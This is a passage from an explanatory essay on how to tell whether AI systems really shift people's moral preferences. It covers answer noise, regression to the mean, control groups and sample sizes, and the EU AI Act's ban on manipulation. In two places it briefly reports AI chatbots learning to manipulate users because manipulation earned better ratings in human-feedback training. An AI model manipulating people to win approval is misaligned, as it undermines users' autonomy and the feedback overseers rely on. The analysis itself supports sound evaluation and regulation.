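The 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions changed their answers to these pairs about 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less so when different features favoured different patients. The changes were therefore not purely random, since people changed their answers more often on choices they found hard.

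The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then had the models choose between patients in 10,000 random pairs. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the models of the same person agreed. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but some people changed much more than others. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, the error rate for the least stable group also rose as time passed after training.

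No AI system was trying to persuade any of these people. If they had been chatting with one between sessions, it would have been easy to blame or credit the chatbot for the changes.

Noise can even make people seem to move toward a system. Suppose a person and an assistant agree on *a* of ten yes-or-no questions, and each of the person's answers flips with probability *p* for no particular reason. The expected agreement next time is:

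$$a(1-p) + (10-a)\,p$$

If each answer has a 10% chance of flipping, someone who agreed on three questions out of ten will agree on 3.4 on average, and someone who agreed on nine will agree on 8.2. A company that tracked only its most sceptical users would see their agreement rise, even though the assistant had not influenced anyone.

A control group solves this problem because its answers are just as noisy. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the system's effect. The researchers must question both groups equally often because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, asking people for their preferences can shape those preferences. The groups may also have to be large. If 10% of people in the control group change their answer to a question and the system raises this to 12%, each group needs about 3,800 people, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting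 the difference.

A control group shows how much a system changes people on average, but not which people it changed. In that example, about 10 of every 12 people who switched would have done so anyway, and their answers look the same as those of the other two. A person's choices alone are therefore not enough to judge whether their change was legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends asking people for the reasons behind their choices, which would also help to separate reflection from fatigue. But people may not notice what influenced them, as happened with the users of the writing assistants, so their reasons are limited evidence too.

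### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union already has a law that judges the process. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions:

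1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

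All four conditions must hold, and a plausible causal link must connect the techniques to the behaviour and the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better ratings in training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate its simulated users in this way. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

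Ordinary persuasion remains legal. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the guidelines as allowing a system to appeal to people's reason and emotions if it explains its objectives and how it works. Another firm, Wiggin, lists factors that help decide whether a system's persuasion is allowed: how transparent the system is, whether its design undermines autonomy, whether it complies with other laws, and whether the user consented. Apart from compliance, these factors are close to Ammann's criteria.

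The law also needs a baseline, since its test depends on what people would otherwise have decided. The guidelines take one from consumer law, based on how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its manipulation to each user, regulators may consider the effect on the particular person instead. Under consumer law, accurate information can also be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. The ban could therefore cover some one-sided but truthful persuasion that Kanwal and Tran's constraint on beliefs might allow.

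The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the changes that could raise an agreement score. The guidelines mention physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, with examples such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. The number of people affected counts toward significance, but the effect on each person must still be material. A feed that slightly moved millions of people's opinions, as X's algorithm seems to do, would probably not meet this requirement even if a court considered its techniques manipulative. Neither would an app that sold someone a few boxes of clearance decorations. Under the guidelines, regulators should interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

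A regulator pursuing such a case would have to show that the system's techniques plausibly caused the behaviour, not just that users behaved differently afterwards. The strongest evidence would be a comparison with similar people who had not used the system. The company is usually best placed to make that comparison, but it has little reason to want the result.
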